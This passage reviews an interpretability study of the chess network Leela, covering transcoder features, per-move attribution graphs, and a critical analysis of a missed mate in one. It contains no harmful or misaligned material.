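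For the feed-forward steps they used transcoders. Unlike an autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts what the step will output from what it receives:

f = Top30(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D f + b_D

Top30 keeps the 30 most active of 16,384 features on each square and sets the rest to zero. The attention steps have the same number of features, again with 30 active per square. The activation of an attention feature on square i is

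f_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

where A_ij is the attention that square i pays to square j, and w · x_j is the amount of the relevant information on square j. This sum shows which squares an activation came from. For example, a feature on h7 might be active mainly because of a bishop on d3.

Three chess players rated the consistency of each feature's activations from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for Leela's individual neurons. For 21 features, the researchers wrote explicit chess rules and compared them with the activations. In the table, precision is the share of activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active.

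| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square the player's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The square the preferred move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square an opposing rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

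The features for pieces and bishop moves match their names well, but the tactical features don't. The mate-threat feature is inactive in nine out of ten cases that fit its rule, and a third of its activations don't fit the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall mainly to feature splitting, as in the knight on f3 example, and say that their strict scoring also lowers precision. If so, "mate threat" is too broad a name for this feature. It may detect a narrower pattern that nobody has described, or one that only partly overlaps with mate threats. The 21 features are also a tiny selection from about 490,000, so they don't show how many of the others would match a rule.

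### Building a graph for one move

The researchers build a separate graph for each move they want to explain. They remove each active feature in turn by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, let the rest of the network run normally, and record how much the move's probability changes. In the case studies, they keep the 200 most influential features. They then remove each of these again to see which later features change, and draw a link where the change is large enough. Every feature in the graph has therefore passed an intervention test, which many probing studies do not include.

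For a knight sacrifice on g6 like the one Jenner and colleagues analysed, the graph shows rook-attack features on h4 feeding into features on g6. The mating rook will land on h4. This agrees with the look-ahead results, which came from a different method and a different Leela network.

The graphs for a position's two most likely moves usually have little in common. The average overlap between the 100 most influential features for each move corresponds to about 13 shared features. This falls to about 3 when Leela gives one move a much higher probability and rises to about 24 when both moves start from the same square. Lin and colleagues describe the low overlap as parallel reasoning about different moves. The network's design must account for some of the low overlap, since Leela scores a move from the vectors for its starting and target squares, and different moves usually involve different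 squares.

### A missed mate in one

In the main case study, White can mate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+), supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because a black knight on g7 blocks it. Yet Leela's first choice is to capture that knight with a pawn (fxg7+, 35.8%). The mate receives 28.8%, and another queen capture, Qxd7, receives 26.1%. This failure is unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

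Three attention features carry information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%. A stronger edit, with a factor of −2, lowered it to 0.7%. The smaller drop is the better estimate of how much these features matter, because a factor of −1 already removes a feature completely and −2 makes its value negative, which never happens in normal use.

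The next experiment comes closer to changing how Leela represents one specific fact about the position. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank. In this position it is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, and the mate's probability fell to 9.32%. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 also weakened or became inactive. This edit is similar to the test proposed in an earlier section, which was to add a threat to one piece and check whether Leela responds appropriately. The response here makes sense in chess terms, but a matched control, such as copying an unrelated feature of the same strength to h7, would make the result much more convincing.

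The researchers traced Leela's hesitation to White's pawn on g2, which protects the queen on h3. In one test they removed the pawn from the board, and in another they left it there but removed the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the pawn feature on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
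| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Removing the feature has almost the same effect on the probability Leela gives the mate as removing the pawn, and it changes Leela's first choice of move. This is good evidence that Leela uses the feature to represent the pawn. But the pawn's location is part of the input, so the study's clearest causal result concerns a fact Leela was given rather than a concept it had to learn.

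Lin and colleagues' explanation of why the pawn matters is less well supported. They argue that the pawn makes the queen and the king's surroundings seem safe, so Leela plays too cautiously and misses the win, which they call "defensive fixation". Removing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%, and the exchange feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected. But suppressing the exchange feature directly, again with a factor of −2, raised the mate's probability by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature. It also raised the probability of Qxd7, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminated that move.

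They also tested a second route. Removing the pawn feature makes a feature for checks by an opposing rook or queen disappear from g2 and become active on g7. Copying the original activation from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ only from 35.78% to 32.58%, whereas removing the pawn feature lowered it to 1.20%. The two routes may combine with others, but these tests leave most of the pawn feature's effect unexplained.

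A simpler explanation is that the alternatives are only good moves while the pawn is there. Without the pawn on g2, White's queen on h3 is unprotected, so an immediate mate becomes much more urgent. The scores before the softmax are consistent with this. Removing the pawn feature lowered the scores of the two alternatives by 3.1 and 4.2 and raised the mate's score by 1.5. Even if the mate's score had stayed the same, the other changes would have raised its probability to about 68%.

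If fxg7+ and Qxd7 also win in the original position, Leela's training may do little to favour the mate over them. Schut and colleagues note in their preprint that AlphaZero's training doesn't penalise slow wins, and Leela is trained in much the same way. The case study doesn't report how good the other two moves are. An engine evaluation of all three moves, with and without the pawn, would help to show whether Leela overweights defence or simply has several ways to win.

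### Names and gaps

Testing features by intervention from the start avoids one of the main weaknesses of probing. But a feature's effect on a move doesn't confirm that it represents the concept it is named after, as Litman's supposed fork detector showed. The researchers choose the name after looking at the positions where the feature is most active. Checking features against rules helps test these names, but tactical features match their rules least well.

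The graphs can also leave out important parts of the computation, because they can't show anything the sparse features fail to capture. The features explain at least 60% of the variation in each step's output, with the lowest figures for attention in the middle layers. The researchers remove features from the original network, so the features' approximation error doesn't change the rest of the forward pass. Removing features one at a time also understates the importance of concepts that several layers represent in similar ways. The three bishop features have output vectors with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, so when one is removed the others can largely replace it.

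The explanations of particular moves come from a handful of positions in a single network. A stronger test would fix a feature's name and rule in advance, then use the rule to select hundreds of new positions. For the rook-coverage feature, these could be positions where a capture works only because a rook can't recapture. Copying the feature to the capture square should make Leela reject the capture. Copying it to another square, or copying a different feature to the capture square, should not have this effect.
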